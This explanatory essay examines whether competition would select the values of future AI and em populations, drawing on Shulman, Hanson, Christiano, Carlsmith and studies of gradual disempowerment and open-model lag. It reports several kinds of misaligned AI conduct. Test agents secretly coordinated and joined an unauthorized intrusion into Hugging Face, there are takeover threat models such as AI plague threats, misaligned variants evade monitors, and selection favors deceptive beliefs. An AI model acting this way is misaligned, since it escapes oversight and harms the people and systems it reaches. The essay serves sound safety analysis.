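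Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a power that could destroy its rival by striking first but would lose 90 percent of its inhabitants to retaliation. If those inhabitants were self-interested ems, each would face a 90 percent chance of death, whereas a superorganism could use captured resources to build new hardware and then restore its lost members from saved states.

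Attitudes that people already hold could lead ems to accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third thought the person would survive, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. Ems who didn't expect to survive through their copies might still accept deletion, as a soldier accepts death for a country. Even an em who cared only about her own future selves would want those selves to care about one another.

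*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 comment on "Emulations Go Foom" in which Shulman called copying a template an easy way to build cartels with "an utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale". Instead of hiring thousands of specialists, a project could scan a few experts who shared an ideology and copy them into millions of workers with the same initial aims.

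Cartels usually break down because each member gains by secretly selling more than its share. Copies who care only about the group's success have no such motive, which could keep wages from collapsing. Suppose a lineage develops an unusually skilled em, and the hardware for each copy costs $1 an hour. A million copies could earn $3 an hour each, but ten million would push the wage down to $1. The group would make a profit of $2 million an hour with a million copies and none with ten million. A superorganism could stop at a million without help from patents or courts, and spend the profit on further research. Wages in that trade would stay above subsistence until another group matched its skill.

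Hanson replied in 2008 that profit-seeking projects would choose people for sanity and earning power, and that such people were unlikely to be pathologically loyal. "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" he asked. Shulman answered that workers who could act as a cartel would bring in higher profits. He added that the copies would know that splitting up might set off the ruthless competition they feared, and that they could settle disagreements by voting and enforce the results.

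### Hanson's reply, applied to AI

Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) gives a fuller answer. It is about ems, but much of it is also relevant to AI systems that share one set of *weights*, the numbers a neural network learns in training.

Hanson observes that values are shared more closely within a brain than within a family or species, and more closely within a team or firm than within a nation. He infers that sharing values becomes harder as groups grow. If copying makes sharing values somewhat easier, groups should become somewhat larger, but not nearly large enough for one group to run the world.

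This comparison is weak for exact copies, because the people in families and nations differ from the start. The cells of a human body are a closer match. Trillions of them, with nearly identical genes, cooperate, and many die when the body needs them to. Cancer begins when a cell's genes change, but an operator can check a copy of the software against the original much more strictly than a body can check its cells.

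Hanson also doubts that a mind's values sit in a small separate file that every part of a large system could easily share. As the parts adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and the differences could be hard to find and remove. The way neural networks learn supports this doubt, since training shapes skills and values in the same weights. Copies that start each task from unchanged weights mostly avoid the problem, but it returns if developers retrain them for different jobs or let them build up long memories.

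Copies with identical weights can still have different goals. If a developer rents copies of one model to two rival companies, the copies will work against each other. Whether copies form one group therefore depends partly on who instructs them.

Hanson also objects that a single template adapts poorly. Ems in different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. A group that keeps only one template may end up with an em who is best on average but worse at each job than a specialist. This is less of a problem for a general AI model, which can do many jobs from the same weights with suitable instructions. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* lists merging among the advantages of digital workers, though Patel is only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

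Copies of one AI model still share the same gaps. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) illustrates this with work that requires both coding and writing. It combines the two skills with a harmonic mean, an average that gives extra weight to the weaker one. A coder with a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing scores 1.8 alone, as does a writer with the reverse. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills and scores 5. By the same formula, an AI model with a skill of 3 in both beats either specialist working alone, but a million copies of it still score 3. A company could combine several different models, but that might bring back the differences in values that copying had removed.

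Hanson's claim that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly has the best support from current AI. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks because they worked at cross-purposes, lost information at handoffs or checked results badly. In other tests, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent. But these failures are largely practical, and developers may learn to fix them.

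Agents can also coordinate in ways nobody intended. During cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared store of software packages and used it to build a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the test would grade them. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorized intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

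Finally, Hanson argues that property, contracts and trade provide most of the gains from coordination more easily. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not feed them, and nobody had to make them loyal to a collective. An em could agree before her creation to start with certain resources and stop running when she could no longer pay. Ems would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from theft or enslavement by other lineages, and applying the same rules among copies would take little extra effort. Because evolution has already adapted people to loyal teams, making them more loyal might also weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

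*The Headless Firm* (2026) gives some support to this view, arguing that AI lowers both the cost of buying services in a market and the cost of managing them inside a firm. A company that hires specialized agents can replace a poor performer immediately, while a badly run internal department may survive for years. The paper predicts that firms will become either large or small, depending on how quickly knowledge in their field goes out of date. But trade among AI agents is not yet simple. Hadfield and Koh point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that the agents lack the systems of legal identity and registration that make people and firms willing to sign contracts.

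In a late addition to his post, Hanson granted that training would have a natural scale, with all the workers in some range of tasks being copies of one intensely trained em. These copies would coordinate a little better because their values matched. For AI, that range could be very wide, because a leading model is very expensive to train and can work in many occupations. Hanson's reasoning therefore allows for larger groups of copies among AIs than he expected among ems.

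### Firms without conflicting interests

*Agency costs* are part of the reason one big firm does not produce everything. These are the losses that occur because workers and managers have different goals from the people they work for. Employees may shirk, hide information or protect their own departments. Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that copies of one AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human mental abilities) would eliminate most of these costs. If every worker wants what the chief executive wants, the company can keep growing past the point where human companies stop.

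Mergers would then become more attractive. Suppose one monopolist makes chips, another builds them into computers, and neither has any other costs. If customers buy 100 − *P* computers at price *P*, the chipmaker earns the most by charging $50 per chip, and the computer maker by charging $75 per computer. They sell 25 computers and earn $1,875 between them. A merged company would charge $50 per computer, sell 50 and earn $2,500, so the owners and customers would both gain. In human companies, the cost of managing a larger organization can cancel this gain.

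*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* finds no efficiency reason against letting copies of one AGI control even a whole economy. Some governments might therefore nationalize everything under a single AGI, perhaps one that served a supreme leader, and outcompete countries that did not.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised several objections in the comments. In his experience, employees of large companies often share the company's aims but cannot follow its enormous plan, and loyal AI workers might have the same trouble. He also noted that antitrust laws already stop profitable mergers. Finally, he asked what would make an inefficient country disappear, since without war there may be no process that removes it.

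Dai replied that a company could run its divisions almost as separate businesses and still have them charge one another efficient prices. Inefficient countries might survive but lose influence, and military rivalry would add to the pressure. Dai recalled that many in the West favored central planning while the Soviet economy seemed likely to pull ahead, and admitted that this was also a warning about predicting the future from theory. Shah came to agree that agency costs were probably larger than the other costs of size, but his doubts about politics still seem reasonable, since voters or courts could block even an efficient merger.

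Dai also thinks that groups of AGI copies could grow larger than Shulman's em groups. Giving each job to the em who does it best produces a workforce with many different values, whereas copies of an AGI could probably specialize while staying loyal to the group.

Imas and colleagues show how sharply firm size might depend on coordination. In their example, a firm with *m* workers produces this much per worker:

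*F*/*m* = *L* × e^(*φm*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1)

*L* is the workers' skill at their tasks and *y* is their ability to coordinate. The constant *φ*, set at 1.75, measures the gains from dividing up the work. Output per worker is highest when

*m* = *φ*/(1 − *y*) − 1

| Coordination (*y*) | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

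The second formula does not include *L*, so making AI workers more skilled would not by itself make firms larger. When *y* is below 1, a growing market gains more firms, each of limited size. When *y* is above 1, each additional worker raises everyone's output, and one giant AI firm takes over almost all of the market if it is large enough, though smaller markets can still support human firms.

Imas and colleagues stress that these results follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts. Their model contains only one kind of AI, which any firm can rent, so it shows how firms might become concentrated but not how one lineage of AI would displace another. If several giant firms all rented the same AI, competition among them would not select among the values of different AIs.

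Hadfield and Koh describe a related model in which firms can hold many unrelated skills once coordination becomes cheap. The economy then shifts suddenly from many specialized firms to a few that operate across a wide range of industries.

### Alliances and mergers between different minds

Minds with different values might also combine. Bostrom imagined permanent alliances that would rely on mind-scanning and technology for controlling motivation. When plants or animals compete for one niche, the less efficient kind usually dies out, but with such alliances, survival would depend on bargaining as well as efficiency.

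Dai had earlier suggested that AGIs might merge by combining their utility functions, the numerical scores they use to rank outcomes. Suppose two AIs that own 60 and 40 percent of their joint resources build a successor that weights their goals in the same proportions. If the successor keeps those weights, neither set of goals can gain influence at the other's expense, even if one would have won had the AIs kept competing.

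Software can also make commitments that people cannot. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Hadfield and Koh discuss versions in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's code. One program cooperates if the other is identical to it and otherwise betrays. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another. Copies of one program are already identical, so they meet this condition automatically. Unrelated AIs would first have to agree on a program. Also, reading the weights of today's neural networks reveals too little about how a system will behave.

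Shulman proposed a way for distrustful superorganisms to enforce treaties. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would run inside software that all sides could check. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and any one of them could raise the alarm. Regular resets would erase any secrets they had seen, so a country could let them in without giving its rivals military information. Such treaties would be much easier to arrange among a few groups, since three groups have three pairs to satisfy and a thousand groups have almost half a million. Treaties that covered every group would create a singleton.

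### Selection among a few large groups

When copies do combine, selection acts mainly between groups. A perfectly uniform group, like the trillion identical minds in the earlier example, may delete and replace billions of copies a day without any selection among values.

This works only if the uniformity is real. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. If some machines copy themselves too much and nobody can reliably tell them apart from the rest, they take over in every stable outcome, and human consumption falls to zero. A superorganism that could not detect such members would face the same danger.

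Selection also has less variety to act on when there are fewer groups. Hanson's contract lawyers ended up with very low pay because somebody among them would accept it. If willingness to work for low pay follows a bell curve across lineages, the most willing of a million independent lineages would be, on average, about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 0.8 for the most willing of three. Competition among the three could not produce the extreme values that Hanson expects unless new variants kept appearing.

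Luck also matters more when there are only a few groups. Suppose one of two groups grows 1 percent faster per generation because of its values, while chance moves each group's size up or down by about 10 percent per generation. After 100 generations, the group with the advantage would still be behind about a quarter of the time. With thousands of groups holding each set of values, the luck would mostly cancel out. A group that fell behind early might also lose its resources to a rival before its small advantage could help it catch up.

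Some models might spread just because they were already common. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may work better with others of their own type, which would give buyers a reason to choose the type their partners used. An early lead could then grow for reasons unrelated to the model's values.

Large uniform groups, like a uniform singleton, would be vulnerable to a single flaw. In 2008, Yudkowsky raised a similar worry about uploads, imagining smart people who seemed nice at first "all slowly going insane in the same way". A group might keep several different templates as insurance, but this would restore some of the internal variety that selection acts on.

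Selection could still be strong while the groups were forming. Minds that accepted deletion and cared about their copies would displace minds that did not, so the survivors might already have unusual values by the time only a few groups remained. Shulman feared that an em population could become quite inhuman before it coordinated, and he recommended choosing and testing the earliest ems very carefully.

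A large group can also change its own values without selection among its members. If it decides that a new template will be more productive, it can replace every copy at once. Shulman expected that superorganisms in a Malthusian economy would be under enormous pressure to adopt risky changes to their software, including ones that might alter their values. Such a change would appear in the transmission term of Price's equation, and a single update could affect a third of the world's minds.

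## Whether rivals can compete without their values changing

Several firms, governments or large groups of copies could compete for a very long time without their values changing. This would happen if no set of values helped its holders grow faster than others, and if every competitor could pass its values on to its successors intact. Both terms of Price's equation would then be zero. Competition would still determine which designs and business methods spread, but not which values the powerful hold. Writers on the subject call this *decoupling*.

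### Why rivals might grow equally fast

The main argument that rivals can compete without their values changing comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano 2019). Suppose humans control 99 percent of the world's resources, and the other 1 percent belongs to AI systems with goals that no human shares. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI systems, and each group could use its own AI to gather money and hardware in the same way. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much as the AI systems do, so humans would keep about 99 percent.

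The *strategy-stealing assumption* is that for any strategy an AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has one that works about as well. The name comes from game theory, where mathematicians can show that the second player in some games has no winning strategy, because if one existed, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use it too.

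The humans do not need to know yet what they want, because they can gather what Christiano calls flexible influence and decide later how to use it. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and an AI that works for people would build the same mines and power stations, and would act differently only after the competition ended. If the assumption holds, skill still determines which competitors grow, but it is not correlated with their values. A group with shared values that starts with 1 percent of the world's wealth can therefore expect to finish with about 1 percent.

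Christiano treats this as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is a failure of alignment. If people can build very capable AI but cannot choose its goals, building it helps only those who happen to like the goals it ends up with. Other failures could happen even if alignment were easy. An AI that does not need living people could threaten to release a plague, and humans could not make the same threat in return. A small group could threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything. Some simple ideologies might also spread more easily than complicated values.

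One commenter compared the assumption to a gunfighter who plans to copy his opponent and is shot while he watches. The comparison misses part of the point, since the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exists, and either gunfighter could have fired first. But the comparison shows that a majority needs to know it has an enemy, because otherwise it will not think to strike first against a hidden group that is planning a single decisive strike.

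A different problem, which Dai raised in the comments, is that an AI that defers to its users will also carry out their mistakes, while an AI that pursues its own goals does not have this disadvantage. Christiano agreed that people might lose their advantage, for example by handing resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. The assumption is most convincing for ordinary accumulation, where anyone can profit from the same investment, and much less convincing for threats, persuasion and surprise attacks.

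### Whether successors would keep the same values

Equal growth does not guarantee decoupling, because values can also change when one generation of minds designs the next. There are three broad possibilities.

- *One system takes off.* A single system outgrows everyone else and then keeps its values fixed, as Yudkowsky expects.
- *Growth is widespread and delegation is perfect.* Many AI systems design successors, which design successors of their own, and each generation passes on its values exactly. The distribution of values at the start lasts indefinitely.
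- *Competition continues to shape values.* Growth is just as widespread, but nobody can make perfectly faithful successors at an acceptable cost. The starting distribution still matters, but so do chance and selection.

The takeoff could be just as slow, and just as many powers could survive it, whether delegation is perfect or competition continues. The selection argument therefore requires more than a gradual, multipolar takeoff. It also requires some lasting imperfection in how minds pass on their values, or some set of values that grows faster than the rest.

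Small copying errors may matter a good deal. In the AI populations simulated in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), chance and starting conditions largely determined the outcome when models passed on their beliefs without mutation. Even minor random changes between generations gave selection enough variety to favor deceptive beliefs.

Perfect delegation would be easiest if a mind kept its goals in a separate component, because a designer could then replace everything else. Neural networks have no obvious component like this, as Hanson's doubts about superorganisms implied. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that knowledge and values cannot be separated in any real intelligence, because knowledge exists to serve values. If so, a successor that understands the world very differently might also want different things.

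Many AI theorists accept the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The thesis implies that a faithful successor is possible for nearly every set of values, but not that faithful successors are equally easy to build for all of them. The case for continuing competition depends on some being harder to build than others.

### The cost of checking successors

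An agent that cares what its successors want has to test them before giving them power, and it may avoid new designs that it cannot test well. An agent that would let its successors want almost anything can skip the tests and use the new designs at once. Britain failed to keep its American colonies loyal, yet they spread its language and much of its law across a continent. A country that founded only colonies it was sure it could control would have spread its language and law less widely.

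A simple model shows how selection might act on this kind of caution. Suppose a lineage that spends nothing on checking grows by 20 percent per generation, but 10 percent of its successors end up with different values. Each 1 percent of its surplus spent on checking halves the share that drift and slows growth a little. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them.

| Share of surplus spent on checking | Successors that drift | Growth of the original values per generation |
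|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 8.0% |
| 2% | 2.5% | 16.6% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 18.6% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 18.0% |

The original values spread fastest when a lineage uses about 5 percent of its surplus to check its successors for drift and accepts a little drift. A lineage that checks more thoroughly keeps its values purer but grows more slowly. Even a little drift accumulates, and if successors that drift grow as fast as the rest, those with the original values control only about 4 percent of the lineage's resources after 1,000 generations.

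A lineage of minds that don't care about drift could do better still, because it would grow at the full 20 percent and its members would count none of the drift as a loss. If it competed with values growing at 18.6 percent, it could go from 1 percent of the total to 99 percent in about 800 generations. But this works only if successors inherit the indifference. If, in each generation, a tenth of them became attached to a particular goal and started checking their own successors, the lineage would have the same drift problem as everyone else. The argument assumes that a broad attitude such as "any capable successor will do" survives careless redesign better than a specific goal does. That seems plausible, since many different minds could share the attitude, but nobody has shown it.

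Supporters of decoupling can reply that checking successors will eventually take a negligible share of a civilization's resources. A civilization that takes stars apart for energy could easily test each successor ten times over, whereas a disloyal successor might destroy it. It would also have to work out most of the theory of alignment only once. However, the minds it has to check keep improving too. A superintelligent AI could probably make a human-level mind loyal in minutes, but it might find another superintelligence with a new design as hard to check as people find today's systems. And if checking takes so few resources only after thousands of generations, competition will already have influenced which values are left to preserve.

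Caution probably puts a lineage at the greatest disadvantage when resources are unclaimed or designs are untried, because moving first brings such large gains. Once all resources have owners and technology has stopped changing, the average lineage cannot grow, and copying values faithfully becomes relatively more valuable. Values might therefore change quickly during a takeoff and stabilize afterward.

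Continued competition would not necessarily lead every world to the same values. The best policy for each power depends on what its rivals do, so several arrangements may be stable, and the starting point can determine which one emerges. Living things still carry traits that their ancestors evolved hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since.

### Values that coordination cannot protect

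In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith accepts that human workers will not be able to compete with advanced AI, but he distinguishes the work from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard's work serves what the parents care about, and AI could similarly work on behalf of human values. He then assumes that alignment is solved and asks whether good values would still lose.

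He thinks people often confuse two ways in which they might. In a *negative-sum* contest, everyone ends up worse off than under some available alternative. Two countries in an arms race would both rather have smaller arsenals, and two civilizations that burn up resources in a race to settle space would both rather go slower. Coordination can in principle solve such problems, because everyone wants a solution.

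Coordination does not help in the same way when the strategy-stealing assumption fails. Carlsmith uses the example of "locusts", agents that want only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. Suppose burning all of a galaxy's resources on arrival lets a fleet reach the next galaxy 1 percent faster. An AI that wanted paperclips and an AI that wanted happy people would both refuse, since burning the galaxy would leave nothing to make either from. The two could agree to slow down, but a locust has no reason to join them, because burning the galaxy is what it wants to do.

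If two fleets left together at close to the speed of light and one was 1 percent faster, it would reach a galaxy a million light-years away about 10,000 years earlier. But the speed of light limits how much faster a locust could go. If a careful civilization already traveled at 99.99 percent of that speed, a rival that left at the same time could beat it to that galaxy by at most about a century.

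Carlsmith also lists more ordinary handicaps for good agents. They may refuse to lie or steal, have fragile humans to protect, or stop to think about whether a strategy causes suffering. Some rivals may save money by caring less about value drift, as in the model above.

A commenter on the talk put the chance that defense has the advantage in space at perhaps 80 percent, and so estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's value. If defense does have the advantage, the most aggressive values need not take everything. But a strong defense protects only what a civilization already holds, and locusts might still reach most unclaimed galaxies first. The commenter also saw a separate danger in a race to launch probes, which would put people who wanted time to reflect at a disadvantage.

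When a member of the audience questioned the argument, Carlsmith admitted that the locust example is a little unfair. He had picked, from all possible values, the ones that would compete best, and real competition may never produce them. He still expects some pressure in that direction, because an agent that comes to value power for its own sake may gain a small advantage over one that values it only as a means. He also doubts that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, so the winner may depend on where and when the contest takes place.

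A world of locusts might not be worthless. The locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether such minds would be conscious. He suggests that people might feel about such a world roughly as they feel about nature. But he considers the risk serious enough to justify some limits on competition, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values. Such limits frighten him too, and he compares them to Cronus eating his children so that none could overthrow him.

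### Three ways to avoid a future that nobody chose

Assadi asks what could prevent an evolutionary future, one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future does not have to be bad. Not every world with competition counts as one, since a society may set up markets or elections deliberately. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied doesn't count either.

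Competition can produce an evolutionary future without changing anyone's values or selecting among them. This happens if rival powers keep their original aims but devote nearly all their resources to defense. Every power might then regret the result, even if the strategy-stealing assumption holds and delegation is perfect. Assadi points out that a change in values is harder to undo, because a later generation that gains control of its future will choose according to the changed values.

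Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government, which could forbid practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did would also have to last. A world government that broke up after a million years would have governed for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can still support life.

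Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same thing without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing by limiting licenses and dividing the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved along by one each day, and enforced the rules themselves. Countries also cooperated to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Agreements between powers often fail because each side hides its strength or cannot guarantee that it will keep its word later. Assadi discusses several remedies, including large deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks a treaty, and robots that rivals build together to enforce one. But joint engineering has its own dangers. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote nuclear warhead inspection software that looked legitimate to expert readers but secretly approved fakes. The winning program would have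 let a country get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a group ignore its competitors. For a long time, the farmers who displaced hunter-gatherers elsewhere could not reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, and some of the islanders still live by hunting and gathering. In the future, a group might compete ruthlessly until it held territory that nobody could take, when it could safely stop competing and start living by its own values. This is another application of the strategy-stealing assumption.

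Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who gives each of the three safeguards a 40 percent chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones fail, should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. Getting below 1 percent with equal chances would require about 79 percent for each safeguard. The bound assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three and that neither extinction nor an AI takeover happens first. People who expect competing powers to reach good outcomes some other way can reject the first assumption, so the formula is mainly useful for finding where people disagree.

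Many modern practices seem to survive without giving anyone a competitive advantage, which may make the danger look smaller than it is. Assadi suspects that they survive partly because technology changes so quickly. Before the best institutions for one level of technology can spread everywhere, the next level arrives and favors different ones. If technology eventually stops advancing, competition will have much longer to eliminate whatever is less efficient. Rapid change may thus protect particular institutions from selection while rewarding a general willingness to abandon old ones.

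Assadi is also wary of the solutions. A world government could become a tyranny with no outside rivals to expose its failures. And if competition governs history more than choice does, people should doubt that they can redirect it by making good choices.

### How humans could lose influence without selection among AI values

Humans could also lose control of the future even if every AI system keeps the values its makers gave it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this might happen in a slow takeoff without any AI conspiracy.

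One argument is that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. If AI does the work, workers will lose most of that income, and unless governments redistribute it, people will have less to spend on what they want.

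States might change in a similar way. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and can more easily ignore them. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI police would need its citizens even less, and would not have to worry about officers refusing to fire on a crowd. Having the state redistribute AI profits would help people's incomes, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also make people dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

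"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever while their share of economic and political influence shrinks toward zero, like Hanson's rich but marginalized lineage. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials, and people struggle to meet their basic needs.

Competition drives both outcomes, since firms and countries that keep humans in charge may fall behind those that do not. But this competition favors institutions that rely less on people, and it can do so even when the AI systems all have the same values. If every firm used the same obedient model, the firms that gave it the most authority could still displace the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar process in which people voluntarily hand over one function after another, and these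 changes together erode things they value.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, makes the role of dependence more precise. Suppose people need 30 percent of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and this share is also enough to sustain their work and institutions. If the AI doesn't care about people and they can't threaten it, giving them that share is worthwhile only while it would lose more than 30 percent of its output without them. Once it would lose less than that, people stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni assumes that AI will depend less on humans as it grows more capable, but allows that this dependence might not end if new kinds of human work keep appearing.

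Gradual disempowerment could also remove human choice as a restraint on selection among AI values. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that developers, customers and regulators already influence which AI models people use, copy or ban. Boudry and Friederich expect these choices to favor docile systems. When people have less money and authority, their preferences have less effect on which systems spread.

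Mohseni reaches a related conclusion about populations of AI systems. If variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, alignment lasts only while something reliably penalizes the misaligned ones. Suppose an aligned system gives people 10 percent of its earnings and a rival variant gives them nothing. If monitors catch the rival one time in five and take half of its earnings when they do, it keeps 90 percent on average, the same as the aligned system. If they catch it less often, it grows faster than the aligned system.

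Selection of this kind could still take a long time. In simulations from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), AI populations typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations to approach the fastest-growing type, or about 12 to 42 years if a generation lasted a week. During that time, AI agents might take over some of the enforcement from humans. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) suggests giving them principles that restrict trade with selfish partners, so that selfish agents lose business even when no human is watching.

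## What current AI development shows about leads and imitation

Several companies in the United States and China now train advanced AI models, and those that fall behind usually reach the leaders' earlier level within months. So far this resembles the race among many rivals that the selection argument depends on. That could change, because in 2026 AI began to speed up the research that produces better AI, and the United States moved to cut Chinese companies off from American chips and models.

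### How far the followers trail

Researchers most often measure the gap between closed models, which companies keep on their own computers and rent out, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gathers several estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one from the UK's AI Security Institute.

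| Published | Ability tested | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cybersecurity (UK institute) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The later figures come from narrower tests, so the table does not show that the lag doubled in a year. The measured lag also depends on the test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate.

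Even the longer lag may understate the leaders' lead time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open one. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the closed model Claude Fable 5 scored 60. The 3.4 months are the time since the leaders were at 51, whereas lead time is how long the follower will need to reach 60. The two are equal only if the follower now advances as fast as the leaders did. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at 8 points on its own index, which corresponds to the lag of four months. A follower moving at half the leaders' speed would need eight months to gain those points.

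Companies also use models before they release them. If a company used a new model for two months before releasing it, a rival four months behind the released models would be six months behind the company's internal models.

The lag between open-weight models and the best closed models loosely limits the gaps between the companies that sell closed models. A company whose best model was a year behind would be charging for something worse than what people could download for free. It could survive for a while on convenience or existing contracts, but it would have trouble paying for the next round of training. The companies that can still afford to compete are therefore probably within several months of one another, at least in the models they sell.

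### Copying a rival, and the chips it takes

Followers stay close partly through *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, September 2026). In the Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed US official calls distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

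Distillation can shorten a lead but can't easily remove it. A follower has to wait for access to the stronger model, then collect enough of its answers and train on them, and by then the leader may have a better model. The leader can lengthen this delay by blocking suspicious customers or keeping its best model for its own use, though, as Hanson pointed out, it then loses income.

Chips are a harder obstacle. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling equipment at a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. From this they estimated how much power the buildings could use, and that they held the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times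 its capacity, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips by the performance of each and conclude that Huawei will also produce only about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

Chinese companies have made up for some of this shortage by renting chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report from October 2026, put China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s that year, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure equals about twelve Horingers. A US rule that took effect on November 19 threatens this access. According to a November note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power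 to Chinese companies.

That month, unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost the access entirely. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, a commentary on the curbs, estimates that the American lead, previously three to six months, has grown to nine. This is one commentator's figure, but an increase is plausible because smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation had all helped Chinese developers keep up, and the United States and its AI companies acted against all three at about the same time.

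If the curbs work, they will weaken the assumption that imitation speeds up along with invention. A company that uses AI to do research needs chips to run the AI and more chips to carry out its experiments. A follower with the same software but a tenth of the hardware would get less research done.

Theft could undo a lead much faster. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI able to replace human researchers, and perhaps the model's weights. These ways of catching up affect selection differently. A company that trains its own model adds another lineage, with values that may differ from the leader's, whereas one that steals the weights adds a rival owner but no new lineage, since it starts by running exact copies of the leader's AI. Distillation falls in between, because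 the student model learns some of the teacher's habits but gets the rest of its character from its own training.

Chip controls might reduce the number of countries in the race to one, but even if every Chinese company dropped out, several American developers would still be competing.

### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

Whether a lead of several months is large depends on how quickly ability doubles. The most direct evidence about one of the leading companies comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR examined data on released and unreleased models, surveyed the company's use of computing power and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as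 before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

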